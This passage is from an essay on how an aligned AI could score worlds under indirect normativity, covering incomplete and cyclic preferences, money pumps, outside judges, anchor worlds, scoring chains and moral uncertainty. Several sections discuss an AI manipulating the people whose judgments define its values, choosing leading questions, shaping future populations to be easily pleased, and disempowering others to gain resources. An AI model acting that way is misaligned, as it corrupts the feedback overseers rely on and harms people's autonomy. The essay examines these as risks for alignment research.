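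An AI can tell that Garden+ is better than Garden by comparing the two worlds under each function in the set. Giving each world a range instead, such as 50 to 80 for Garden and 51 to 81 for Garden+, might be simpler, but the AI could not tell from the ranges alone that Garden+ is better, because they overlap almost completely.

The set also ranks some gambles. Neither Garden nor Stars is better than Blend, which is worth 65 on both functions. But an even chance of Garden or Stars is worth 70 on both, so the deliberator prefers that gamble to Blend. If the AI can toss a coin, it has a reason to reject Blend that it could not find by comparing worlds in pairs.

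The set is unique only in a weak sense. A 2002 draft of the paper, signed Manolo Sr., shows that two sets represent the same preferences if adding, rescaling and shifting their functions generates the same larger family. A designer can therefore multiply the community scores by four and leave the discovery scores alone without changing any of her verdicts.

### Cycles, and Eckersley's argument

A deliberator with a gap gives too few verdicts to determine a single scale, but a deliberator's verdicts can also contradict each other. If she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a utility function that matched her verdicts would have to score A higher than itself. Adding more functions to the set doesn't help, because none of them can match all three verdicts.

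We might expect long reflection to remove cycles. But population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people, offers cycles whose every step looks compelling. Peter Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, discusses several that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius discovered. Here is one:

1. Some population of very happy people, all equally well off, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, however large. Call the happy population A and an enormous barely happy one D.
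2. D is better than C, an equally large population in which everyone is slightly worse off than in D.
3. C is at least as good as a mixed population of the same size, in which a few people are very happy and the rest are even worse off than people in C. (This is a preference for equality, and it applies if the badly off group is large enough.)
4. The mixed population is no worse than A, because it consists of the people in A, made slightly happier, plus extra people whose lives are worth living.

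So A is at least as good as D, D is better than C, C is at least as good as the mixture, and the mixture is no worse than A. If the ranking were complete, the mixture would be at least as good as A, which would make A better than itself.

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, concludes that AI systems should not use an exact utility function for high-stakes decisions. Any such function has to violate at least one of the principles in the paper's impossibility theorems, and he thinks it would be irresponsible for designers to choose which one while people disagree so much. Learning the function from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because the finished function still ranks every outcome. A fixed exchange rate between, say, total and average wellbeing doesn't avoid it either, because a rate that seems sensible today may let the total swamp the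 average if the population grows enough.

He proposes two ways of making the objective uncertain. The first is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs of worlds unranked. He proves that at least two steps of the cycle must be left unranked. If only one were, the remaining steps would still connect its two worlds, and transitivity would rank them.

The second is a probability for each comparison, such as a 70% chance that A is better than D. Every complete ranking contradicts at least one of the four steps, so the chances of each step being wrong must add up to at least 100%. At least one step therefore has a 25% or higher chance of being wrong. In a cycle with n + 1 steps, at least one step has a chance of 1/(n + 1) or higher.

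His argument is strongest against designers who write down a utility function now. Under indirect normativity, the deliberators could study Arrhenius's theorems for centuries and find good reasons to give up one of the principles. If they don't, a partial order describes their conclusion better than a probability does. An AI that stores only the number 0.5 would treat "we are sure that neither is better" the same as "there is a 50% chance that A is better", though these are different verdicts. Such probabilities also don't measure how much better one world is than another.

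Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and the conjecture could fail if every function in the set gives a higher score to plans that gain the AI more resources. The functions' different rankings of Garden and Stars would not then protect anyone from an AI that could gain resources by disempowering them.

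### Repairing cycles

A designer could instead repair the cycles mechanically. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav (2023), compares two methods. One looks for the complete ranking that requires the fewest changes to the verdicts. If the deliberators rank A over B, B over C and C over A, reversing any one verdict removes the cycle, so three rankings are equally close, each with a different world at the top. Random, often incomplete verdicts on seven options had about 36 equally close rankings on average. Finding even one is computationally hard when the list of options is long.

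Minimizing the number of reversed verdicts ignores how sure the deliberator is of each one. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to both C and D, and both C and D to A. Her preference for A over B is part of two cycles, and it is the only verdict whose reversal breaks both. The method therefore reverses it, even if it is the verdict she would defend most firmly.

The other method, HodgeRank, scores the options so that the differences between scores fit the verdicts best by least squares. It is fast, and its scores are unique apart from the choice of zero. But it gives every option in the simple cycle of three the same score, which replaces the deliberator's three strict preferences with ties she never expressed. It can also reverse verdicts that were consistent with each other. In random tests with ten options, HodgeRank preserved every consistent group of verdicts in only about a third of cases.

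These repairs concern rankings of worlds, but a utility scale also has to fit choices between gambles, and niplav found no satisfactory method for repairing inconsistencies in those choices. HodgeRank can use strengths of preference, but that format cannot represent some of the common inconsistencies. It seems better to show the deliberators a cycle, use the repair methods to suggest which verdicts they could give up, and let them decide.

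### What the AI should do with a gap

One option is to **force a choice**, as Christiano's 2012 proposal does. The designer gets a usable scale but cannot see which distances on it were verdicts and which were guesses. Repeating the choices may not reveal which worlds the deliberators could not rank. Suppose people always choose Garden+ over Garden but split evenly when they compare either one with Stars, much like the language models that Ajayi and colleagues tested. Either incomparability or a very small difference in value would explain this pattern.

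**Average over the set.** As long as every function has some positive weight, the average matches every preference the deliberator has, so the AI never picks an option when a better one is available. This is the kind of single function Aumann was looking for, and the AI can maximize it as usual. But the choice of weights settles the cases she left open. With equal weights, Stars beats Garden by 75 to 65. With three quarters of the weight on community, Garden wins by 72.5 to 67.5. Even "equal weights" means little, because multiplying the community function by four leaves all her verdicts intact but gives Garden the higher plain average. Anchor worlds can fix the units, but then the choice of anchors may decide between Garden and Stars.

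**Choose any undominated option.** An option is undominated if no available option is better. This rule doesn't require the AI to rank worlds that the deliberators could not, and Eckersley mentions choosing at random as one way to apply it. The AI would have no reason to spend resources on turning a Garden into a Stars. The rule runs into problems when the AI makes several choices in a row.

Suppose the AI is on course for Garden+ and gets the chance to switch to Stars, then from Stars to Garden. The rule allows both switches. If the AI makes them, it ends up with Garden when it could have kept Garden+. This is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards. The example goes back to the philosopher Ruth Chang. In his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson uses it to argue that rationality requires complete preferences. He holds that a sequence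 of choices can be irrational only if some choice in it is. He concludes that if no single choice here was irrational, the fault must lie in the preferences.

Thornley replies that the AI need not make the second switch. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it previously turned down. After giving up Garden+, it may keep Stars but may not take Garden. This policy prevents every money pump for completeness. It also never requires the AI to act against a preference, provided that the AI's preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which choices it will face, and it can predict what it would do at each of them. Under those conditions, it will give up Garden+ only if something not worse, such as Stars, will be available. The AI would have to make a bad choice only if Stars were worse than Garden, which the policy forbids it to take. But then Stars would also be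 worse than Garden+, and the AI would not have made the first switch.

The dispute is partly about whether past offers should matter. Gustafsson assumes that the rational choice between Stars and Garden does not depend on how the AI got there, but under the policy it does. This seems a minor drawback for a designer, since an AI can keep a record of what it turned down. A more practical worry is that the policy gradually makes the AI act as if it ranked worlds that the deliberators could not. After giving up Garden+, the AI behaves as if Stars were better than Garden, and an early arbitrary choice can restrict many later ones. The AI also won't know centuries in advance which choices it will face, so it may end up with only options worse than one it turned down, though an AI with complete preferences can have the same bad luck.

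In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept Thornley's reply and cite experiments in which people do have incomplete preferences. They also argue that an AI that fills the gaps may push people towards particular careers or forms of society before they have formed a view. They propose systems whose preferences are complete only locally. Such a system ranks all outcomes within a fixed sequence of tasks but doesn't rank outcomes from different sequences, so it has no reason to manipulate its users into giving it easier tasks. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale, and they do not claim that an AI with complete preferences must be unsafe.

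Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticize the aim of putting whole worlds on one scale. People usually trade their values off against each other for a particular purpose, such as choosing a flat, and a utility function can describe those trade-offs reasonably well. A verdict on the entire future has no such limited purpose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have many AI systems, each following norms that people have agreed on for its role, than one system that maximizes humanity's combined preferences. This would not require a complete scale, but people would still have to agree on norms for whichever systems make decisions about the far future.

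**Keep deliberating.** Eckersley's options include asking humans and doing more research, and under indirect normativity the humans being asked are unusually patient. Meanwhile, the AI can favour actions that keep both Garden and Stars within reach. This works well if the deliberators can't rank the two worlds because they lack knowledge. If they have finished deliberating and still can't rank them, more time won't help, and keeping both futures open sacrifices more the longer it continues. A sensible designer would therefore have the AI wait where waiting sacrifices little and otherwise choose among undominated options under Thornley's policy. But the AI can judge whether waiting sacrifices little only if the deliberators can compare a delayed Garden with a prompt Stars, and they may have no verdict on that either.

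## One scale for very different worlds

A deliberator who cannot rank Garden and Stars at least knows what both are like. A powerful AI could bring about much stranger worlds. In one such world, Chorus, minds copy themselves, divide and merge several times a day. Nobody alive today exists there. Its inhabitants care most about something that no current language has a word for, and there may be no definite number of them. Yet Chorus and Garden need scores on the same scale, because the AI may have to choose between Garden for certain and a gamble on Chorus.

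The inhabitants of Chorus know it best, so a designer could let the people of each world score their own world. Alternatively, one fixed group of outside judges could score every world, including worlds they barely understand. Arbital's definition has a single outside judge, the narrator, and Christiano's 2012 proposal also refers everything to one fixed group. The later delegation chain mixes the two approaches, because its judges live in futures the AI is considering, but not necessarily in the world they judge.

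### Letting inhabitants score their own world

Inhabitants have the advantage of seeing the results. Christiano and colleagues would have the AI predict how happy future people would be with a plan, since those people can understand events that we can't.

Suppose Garden's inhabitants give Garden 80 and Chorus's inhabitants give Chorus 90. It doesn't follow that Chorus is better, because each world has its own judges with their own zero and unit:

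$$u(w) = a_w\,s_w + b_w, \quad a_w > 0$$

Here s_w is the score from the inhabitants of w, and a_w and b_w convert it to a common scale. With one score and two unknowns per world, any ranking of the worlds fits the data. An outside judge who scores all the worlds uses the same a and b for each, which avoids this problem.

To use inhabitants' scores, the AI would have to compare different people's well-being. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) distinguish two kinds of comparison. A level comparison concerns who is better off. A unit comparison concerns whose gain or loss is larger. For example, a donor who gives five dollars for a mosquito net loses far less than the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain. In a companion paper, Greaves and Lederman observe that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and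 that the difference between them was larger than the benefit a child gets from an extra scoop of ice cream.

Hardly anyone would deny these comparisons, but we can't derive them from preferences alone. Victoria's preferences rank states of affairs for Victoria, the slave's rank them for the slave, and nothing in either ranking puts the two on a common scale. Someone who thinks well-being is pleasure could compare brain states instead, and someone who thinks it consists of things like friendship and understanding could compare circumstances. But a designer who picks one of these theories builds a view about value into the AI, which indirect normativity was meant to avoid.

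Even if all inhabitants shared a unit, their scores could be misleading, because people adapt to bad circumstances. If a regime raises children to want nothing beyond what it provides, they may grow up to give their world a 95. More information won't necessarily change their minds. Someone could be fully informed and perfectly consistent and still want the life Greaves and Lederman mention, spent counting blades of grass.

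Inhabitants may also favour their world because it is theirs. Christiano worried that, in the delegation chain, this could remove the AI's incentive to gather resources on people's behalf. Suppose the AI wasted an early chance to gain resources that people would later need. Impartial inhabitants would score their world at 50 and the one they missed at 70. If they add 30 points for the world that contains them, theirs scores 80, and the AI loses nothing by having wasted the chance.

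If inhabitants score only their own world and everyone adds the same 30 points, the bonus cancels out when comparing inhabited worlds. But some populations will be more attached to their world than others and add a larger bonus, so the AI would have a reason to prefer worlds with more patriotic inhabitants.

The AI would have a reason to change the inhabitants in other ways too. Christiano and colleagues point out that manipulating our future selves into being delighted may be much easier than serving them well, which might require making money in a competitive economy. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent that learns its values by asking questions could subtly influence the answers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or asking ambiguous or leading questions. An AI that shapes whole worlds also influences who will exist, so it could fill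 a world with people who are satisfied by anything and would all honestly answer 100.

### Separating the judge from the people in the world

Christiano and colleagues respond by having a person in one possible future judge a different possible future, asking the AI what it predicts will happen there. Making Chorus's inhabitants easy to please then doesn't raise its score directly, because none of them supplies the score. It could still help if the judge takes their contentment as a sign that Chorus is good. Christiano and colleagues call this a special case of "decoupled" reinforcement learning, in which the feedback on a situation comes from outside that situation. The AI researcher Tom Everitt proposed decoupled reinforcement learning in 2018.

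They think the basic idea can probably work but admit that the judge may have different preferences from everyone in the world being judged. A judge who values privacy may give Chorus a low score for merging minds that have no use for privacy.

The judge also depends on what the AI can explain. Christiano and colleagues count on honest answers only to plain questions, and they would let the AI describe as chance anything that happens for reasons beyond human concepts. A judge could not tell from such answers whether Chorus achieves what its inhabitants care about most.

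The judge also needs protection from manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, the person concludes that paperclips are wonderful, though an observer would never have noticed anything wrong. They suggest comparing many possible versions of this person who saw different advertisements. Nearly all of them think a world full of paperclips would be bad, so the AI should discount the one who disagrees. To do this, the AI must work out how things could have gone in many other cases, including what other agents might have done, and Christiano and colleagues expect that this may remain an open problem.

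They also found a case in which the defence backfires. If most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, the typical verdict across all those mixtures would come from people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore make an exception to the average and give more weight to judges who live in conditions like those humans are adapted to. This seems right as a precaution, but the judges it favours, whom we have most reason to trust, are as far from Chorus as possible and so understand it least.

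Separation doesn't remove the bias towards one's own world either. A judge living in Garden can still add a bonus for it when comparing it with Chorus. The designer could ask judges only about worlds they don't live in, or use hypothetical deliberators who live in none of the candidate worlds. Christiano had moved away from such hypothetical people partly because they might reach strange conclusions.

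### Imagining oneself in another life

An outside judge needs a way to decide how good Chorus is for its inhabitants. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed that a judge imagine being in another person's position, with that person's health, income, upbringing and tastes, and ask which of two such lives they would prefer. Philosophers call these extended preferences, because they rank combinations of a situation and a person in it.

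In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. A judge could prefer being Makena, with her tastes, and eating meat to being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish. If the judge's preferences between gambles on these lives meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, they determine a utility scale that covers both diners. Suppose the judge is indifferent between being Laurence with fish and a gamble that offers a 60% chance of being Makena with meat and a 40% chance of being Makena with fish. Laurence's fish dinner then lies 60% of the way from Makena's fish dinner to her meat dinner on that scale. The judge's preferences therefore provide a way to compare units of utility across people, which can't be derived from the diners' own preferences about dinner.

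Harsanyi thought that all judges would end up with the same extended preferences. If one person prefers a life of adventure (with a taste for adventure) and another prefers quiet contemplation (with a taste for that), the difference must have causes, such as genes and upbringing. Harsanyi added those causes to the descriptions of the two lives and concluded that everyone would then rank them alike. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, rejects this argument. Olga, for example, values intellectual achievement above money, and Neil has the opposite priorities. Olga's upbringing caused her to prefer an academic's life, and it also causes her to prefer *an academic's life together with an academic's upbringing* to a banker's life with a banker's upbringing. Neil still prefers the banker's life and upbringing. Broome says Harsanyi's argument confuses the causes of a preference with its objects.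 Outside judges may therefore disagree even when the lives are described in full.

Should a judge at least accept Olga's view of her own life? Harsanyi thought so, but Greaves and Lederman show what can happen if judges don't. Imagine that Olga and Neil each want to live in Stars but think that the other would be better off in Garden. They rank the four possible lives as follows, with 4 as the best:

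| Life | Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Neil in Garden | 4 | 2 |
| Olga in Stars | 3 | 1 |
| Olga in Garden | 2 | 4 |
| Neil in Stars | 1 | 3 |

If people are the authority on their own lives, Olga is better off in Stars than in Garden, and so is Neil. Both judges also agree that Olga in Garden is better off than Neil in Stars, and that Neil in Garden is better off than Olga in Stars. Respecting both each person's view of their own life and unanimous judgments therefore produces a cycle in which Olga in Stars is better off than Olga in Garden, who is better off than Neil in Stars, who is better off than Neil in Garden, who is better off than Olga in Stars.

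Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences cannot save the theory that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. A defender of that theory can let judges overrule people about their own lives, but this contradicts the theory. Tying judges' preferences more closely to facts about well-being would prevent the conflict, but a weaker tie leaves most lives incomparable, and a stronger one makes the preferences and the facts depend on each other. This is a serious objection to a theory of what well-being is, but it matters less to a designer. The designer can let the deliberators decide that a contented grass-counter is missing something, although this also lets an outside judge overrule Chorus's inhabitants about Chorus.

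Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, raises a different objection, which applies to Harsanyi's method even for a single judge. Sue Dean, born in 1980, has to compare the lives of Cleopatra and Shakespeare. But plausibly she could not have been born in the first century BC and still have been Sue Dean, so Harsanyi's method asks her for a preference about something impossible. Adler considers several ways out:

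- Sue could leave out whatever she couldn't possibly share with Cleopatra. But the parts left out may affect how good the life is, and she may barely be able to imagine the rest.
- She could picture the scene from inside, as an actor does, thinking "I am Cleopatra". But then she is judging a story. Someone might prefer a gripping story about a drug addict who dies in a street fight to one about a contented accountant, and yet want the accountant's life.
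- She could form her preference while ignorant of who she is. That deprives her of information that a well-informed judge should have, for example about whether she has merely adapted to bad circumstances.

These problems get worse the more a mind differs from Sue's own. If she can't imagine being Shakespeare, she has little hope of imagining being one of the minds, or half of one of the minds, in Chorus.

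Adler would replace empathy with sympathy. Sue cares about Cleopatra for Cleopatra's own sake, without having to imagine being her. She asks which outcomes she would want for Cleopatra, and judges how well off Cleopatra and Shakespeare are. She can take their tastes into account without always following them. For instance, she might want a healthier life for someone who would rather have a more enjoyable one. Sympathy suits an outside judge better because we can care about creatures whose experience we cannot share, though Sue still needs some idea of what is good for them.

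Adler also expects sympathetic judges to disagree. He suggests counting one life as at least as good as another only if every judge ranks it at least as high. This amounts to pooling the judges' utility functions into one set, much like the set that represents a deliberator with gaps. A single dissenter is enough to leave two lives unranked, and Adler acknowledges that critics may find the resulting ranking too incomplete. Pivato's *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2010) also allows gaps. His model ranks some combinations of mental and physical conditions and leaves others unranked, which he argues matches how people think about such comparisons.

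Adler assumes for simplicity that the same people exist in every outcome, and so do Greaves and Lederman. But Garden and Chorus have no inhabitants in common. A judge who knew exactly how good each life in them was would still have to decide how the number of lives affects a world's value, and what to do if nobody can count the lives.

### Anchor worlds

If several outside judges score Chorus, the designer needs some reason to think that 10 points mean the same to each of them. A common approach is to give every judge the same two anchor worlds. If L is the lower anchor, H is the upper one, and s is a judge's private score, then

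$$u(w) = \frac{s(w) - s(L)}{s(H) - s(L)}$$

so that L becomes 0 and H becomes 1 for everyone. "Dead" and "full health" play this role when health economists compare illnesses.

Worlds that share our past make good anchors because judges can check the past against the same records. For example, L could be actual history up to a certain date, followed by a painless end to all life. H could be the same history followed by a thousand years much like the present. Judges today can understand both. A phrase such as "a flourishing future" makes a much worse anchor because it leaves most of the world to the reader's imagination.

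Suppose Ana and Ben use the same private unit and both give extinction 0, but Ana pictures a flourishing future as a pleasant million years on Earth, worth 100. Ben pictures a thriving galaxy, worth 1,000. They also disagree about Garden and Stars:

| World | Ana, private | Ben, private | Ana, anchored | Ben, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Stars | 40 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

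On their private scales, Stars has the higher total, 140 to 100. After anchoring, Garden wins, 0.55 to 0.50. Ben pictured a better anchor, so anchoring shrinks every difference between his scores to a tenth of its proper size. This mistake affects all of his scores, whereas a misunderstanding about Stars alone would have changed just one. The anchor mistake wouldn't affect an AI that followed only Ben.

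The designer can look for such mistakes by adding a third reference world, perhaps one in which the present continues for just a century. If Ana scores it at 0.02 and Ben at 0.002, either they picture the upper anchor differently or they really disagree. No one can tell which from the scores alone, so someone has to go through the details with them. This should be easier for judges who can question the AI about the same fully specified world than for judges who have only a paragraph of description.

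Identical pictures don't guarantee a common unit either. By setting the gap between L and H to 1 for everyone, the designer stipulates that it is equally large for everyone. Imagine a judge who thinks that a thousand more years like the present would be only slightly better than extinction. The denominator in the formula is then tiny, and this judge's other scores become huge. A pessimist who thinks that extinction would be *better* makes the denominator negative, and the formula turns the pessimist's whole ranking upside down. The designer therefore needs anchors that all the judges rank in the same order and consider far apart. (Methods that rescale by the range or variance of each judge's scores make a similar stipulation using the whole list of worlds.)

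### Reaching distant worlds through a chain

Anchors close to the present provide little help in scoring a world a thousand times better, because the judge would have to weigh chances as small as 0.1%. The designer can avoid this by inserting intermediate worlds. Let W₀ be a familiar world and W₁₀ the distant one, with nine worlds in between. For each link, the judge states the chance p at which she is indifferent between the nearer world for certain and a gamble on the next one, with extinction as the alternative. If extinction is 0 and W₀ is 1, then

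$$\frac{u(W_k)}{u(W_{k-1})} = \frac{1}{p_k}, \qquad u(W_{10}) = \frac{1}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{10}}$$

If every answer is 50%, each world is worth twice the previous one and W₁₀ scores 1,024, even though the judge never had to consider a chance below 50%.

But the errors multiply as well. Suppose she slightly overrates the better world each time and answers about 42%, which makes each ratio 2.4 instead of 2. Every link is then off by only 20%, but the result is off by

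$$1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$$

and W₁₀ scores about 6,340. The AI should risk extinction for W₁₀ only if the chance of success is at least about 0.1%. With the inflated score, it would do so at 0.016%.

Independent errors partly cancel. If each link is equally likely to be 20% too high or too low by the same factor, the logarithms of the errors add up like the steps of a random walk, and the typical error after ten links is

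$$e^{\sqrt{10}\,\ln 1.2} \approx 1.8$$

About two-thirds of such chains would then give W₁₀ a score between about 575 and 1,820. Averaging four independent chains through different intermediate worlds, on a logarithmic scale, would reduce the typical error to a factor of about 1.3. So a chain may well be better than a direct guess if the judge's errors are independent, but averaging won't remove an error that all the links share.

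Different judges can handle different links, because each link gives a ratio, which has no unit. They only have to agree on what extinction means and that it scores 0. Each judge needs to understand just two neighbouring worlds, so people who live further along the chain could compare worlds that we can't. But this could also let own-world bias in at every link. If an inhabitant of the later world judges each link and overrates that world by 20%, the errors all point the same way and again multiply to a factor of 6.2. Judges from outside both worlds avoid this bias, but they know less about the worlds they are comparing.

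No single person has compared W₀ with W₁₀, so the final score may also not reflect anyone's opinion. The designer can check part of the chain by finding someone who understands both W₀ and W₅. If the first five links imply that W₅ is 32 times as good as W₀ and this person says 15 times, either the links contain an error or the judges have different values.

A chain also needs small steps, but some steps between Garden and Chorus may be large. Somewhere along the path, people start to merge, and it stops making sense to count them. A judge at that link may only be able to say that the next world is between one and ten times as good as the last. Every later world's score is then uncertain by at least a factor of ten, however carefully people judge the remaining links.

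## Deliberators who are uncertain about ethics

Even a deliberator who understands every world perfectly may not know which moral view is right. Earlier, we used a community function and a discovery function together to represent a deliberator who had concluded that neither Garden nor Stars was better. Another deliberator believes that exactly one of the two functions is correct, but after centuries of reflection she still can't tell which. Her credence (her confidence expressed as a probability) is 60% for the community view and 40% for the discovery view. We assume for now that both views use the same unit.

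| | Garden | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Community view (60%) | 80 | 60 |
| Discovery view (40%) | 50 | 90 |
| Average | 68 | 72 |

The deliberator could give the AI only the averages. It would then prefer Stars, and the averages are all it needs if it has to choose now and simply maximizes expected utility. But they don't show how uncertain she is, so a world that she is certain is worth 72 gets the same score as Stars.

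She could instead report each view's scores together with her credences, which amounts to a probability distribution over scores. The AI can calculate the same averages from this, so it also prefers Stars. But it can also work out how much it would gain by waiting until she knows which view is right. It would then choose Garden if the community view is right and Stars otherwise, for an expected score of 84, 12 more than from choosing Stars now. An AI can't calculate this from the averages alone, or from a separate list of possible scores for each world, because neither shows that Garden is worth 80 in exactly the cases where Stars is worth 60.

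She could instead report only the view she thinks is most likely. The AI would then treat the community view as certain and choose Garden, even if the discovery view rated Stars a thousand points higher than Garden.

### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The rule behind the averages is called maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours an option, expressed as a number. If the deliberator has credence pᵢ in view i, and cᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of action a on that view, the AI should choose the action with the highest value of

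$$EC(a) = \sum_i p_i\,c_i(a), \qquad c_i(a) = \sum_w P(w \mid a)\,u_i(w)$$

The right-hand formula is the action's expected utility, using view i's scores for worlds. The left-hand formula averages these expected utilities over moral views.

*Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) illustrates the rule with someone deciding whether to eat meat. The meal raises her welfare by 10 and lowers the animal's by 100. She has 80% credence that only human welfare counts, which gives the meal a value of 10, and 20% credence that animal welfare counts equally, which gives it a value of −90. The expected choiceworthiness of eating meat is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−90) = −10. Abstaining is worth 0, so she should abstain, even though she thinks the meal is probably fine.

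Hänni and Popper call maximizing expected choice-worthiness the standard position in the literature. It appeals mainly because it treats doubt about ethics like any other doubt. For example, someone with a mild headache wouldn't take a pill they thought was probably harmless but had a 20% chance of being lethal. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord defend the rule but note that others had often suggested it without giving much positive argument.

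One positive argument adapts a theorem Harsanyi proved about groups of people. Suppose that each moral view's ranking of gambles satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the deliberator's overall ranking does too, and that she ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every view does. Then, as Hänni and Popper explain, her overall utility function must be a weighted sum of the views' utility functions (plus a constant), with no negative weights. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. They could be her credences in the views, or she could give her favourite view a weight of 1 and the others 0.

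Her choices don't reveal her credences either. A view with a credence of 50% has the same influence as one with a credence of 5% whose scores are ten times as large. Hänni and Popper point out that anyone who is free to set the credences or the units can describe *any* weighted sum as maximizing expected choiceworthiness. The rule therefore has content only if something fixes the units. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* treats one agent's uncertainty about its own utility function as a simpler problem than disagreement between people, because an agent can't extort or bargain with itself. The scales of the utility functions are still arbitrary, though, so she can't simply average the functions.

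### The two-envelopes problem

Suppose the deliberator has to compare an ordinary human life, type X, with the life of one of the minds in Chorus, type Y. She knows everything about both, but she gives 50% credence to each of two moral views. On the low view, a Y life is worth 0.1 X lives, and on the high view, it is worth 10.

If she uses the value of an X life as her unit, a Y life is worth on average

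$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5.05$$

Suppose a deliberator gives equal credence to two views about the value of a Y life. On the low view it is worth 0.1 X lives, and on the high view it is worth 10. Its average value is 5.05 X lives, so the AI should prefer creating one Y to creating one X. But she could equally well use a Y life as her unit. An X life is then worth 10 Y lives on the low view and 0.1 on the high view, so its average value is 5.05 Y lives, and the AI should prefer creating an X. Depending on the unit she uses, either kind of life can seem to be worth about five times as much as the other.

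The name comes from an older puzzle in which someone picks one of two envelopes, knowing only that one contains twice as much money as the other. A careless calculation suggests that they should swap, whichever envelope they hold. *Reducing Suffering's Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* develops a moral version in which two elephants and a human are about to suffer, and we can press a button to save either the elephants or the human, but not both. The essay assumes for illustration that an elephant has a quarter of a human's neurons. If moral weight is equally likely to be the same for every animal or proportional to the number of neurons, saving the elephants is worth 1.25 times as much as saving the human, and saving the human is worth 1.25 times as much as saving the elephants.

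In the case of X and Y, the contradiction disappears once we write down what each calculation assumes about the views' units. Let an X life be worth 1 on the low view and k on the high view. Then a Y life is worth 0.1 on the low view and 10k on the high view, and the averages are

$$E[X] = \frac{1 + k}{2}, \qquad E[Y] = \frac{0.1 + 10k}{2}$$

The AI should prefer Y if k is above 0.1 and X if it is below. Using X as the unit sets k to 1. Using Y as the unit makes 0.1 equal to 10k, so it sets k to 0.01. The deliberator's choice of unit therefore changes k, the weight of one view relative to the other, by a factor of 100, though she thought she was choosing for convenience. She could avoid favouring either calculation by taking the geometric mean of 0.1 and 10, which makes the two lives equally valuable whichever unit she uses. But this sets k to 0.1, which she would also need to justify.

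The problem doesn't arise if her doubt is about facts. Reducing Suffering gives the example of someone who measures pleasure by the firing of certain neurons. She knows that a human's pleasure is 1, but thinks two elephants' pleasure is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The human's value is the same in both cases, so the elephants' expected value of 1.25 is higher. Averaging the ratio of the human's value to the elephants' instead would be a mistake, because it ignores how much there is to gain or lose in each case.

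The description of Chorus should already include what its minds feel. If the AI doesn't know this, it should divide its probability between different versions of Chorus and have the deliberator score each one. The remaining doubt is moral, and it is harder to handle. Reducing Suffering concludes that no single correct ratio exists, and warns against averaging different moral weights unless one admits that the scaling is arbitrary.

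*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* is more hopeful, but agrees that the choice of unit can change the results radically. Using human welfare as the fixed unit tends to give other animals higher priority than using animal welfare does. According to the essay, anyone who averages should state the comparison openly and, ideally, justify it. A human deliberator might justify using X as the unit by saying that she knows from experience how bad a toothache is, and that her doubts about Chorus give her no reason to revise that judgment. This is a decent argument, but an inhabitant of Chorus could use it to keep Y fixed.

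### Where a common unit could come from

The deliberator could supply the unit herself. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, proposes that a difference in value on one view equals a difference on another if the two count the same when she weighs up her options under moral uncertainty. This resembles the earlier method of using gambles to find out how far apart two worlds are, except that the gamble is now on which moral view is right. A designer could ask how confident she would have to be in the community view to be indifferent between Garden and Stars. If the answer is c*, and u_C and u_D are the two views' scores, then

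$$\frac{u_C(\text{Garden}) - u_C(\text{Stars})}{u_D(\text{Stars}) - u_D(\text{Garden})} = \frac{1 - c^*}{c^*}$$

In the table, Garden is 20 points ahead on the community view and Stars is 40 points ahead on the discovery view. These scores fit a deliberator who would be indifferent between the two options if her credence in the community view were two-thirds. If she says she would be indifferent at 50% instead, the two gaps should be equal, so the designer should double the community scores. With her actual credence of 60% in the community view, the AI would then choose Garden.

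Riedener proves that a common scale exists if each moral view and the deliberator's overall ranking meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the ranking agrees with the views whenever they are unanimous. The scale is unique apart from its zero and unit. Riedener explicitly presents this part of the proposal as a definition, not a discovery about value. The definition explains what a comparison between views means, but a deliberator who has no idea where her point of indifference lies can't use it to find that point.

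Suppose someone who has always thought that only pleasure matters starts to suspect that beauty matters as well. She has to decide how much pleasure is worth on the new view compared with the old one. On a purely subjective account, any answer would do as long as it was consistent with her other answers. Riedener objects that she could then decide on a whim that pleasure would be worth 113.27 times as much if beauty also had value. *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Riedener 2019) had argued that correct comparisons result from ideal deliberation guided by norms for forming beliefs. The book gives three examples of such norms, which are to prefer simpler sets of credences, to change beliefs no more than the evidence requires, and to prefer beliefs that support each other. Nothing in her new evidence is about pleasure, so by the second norm she should normally keep its value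 the same on both views.

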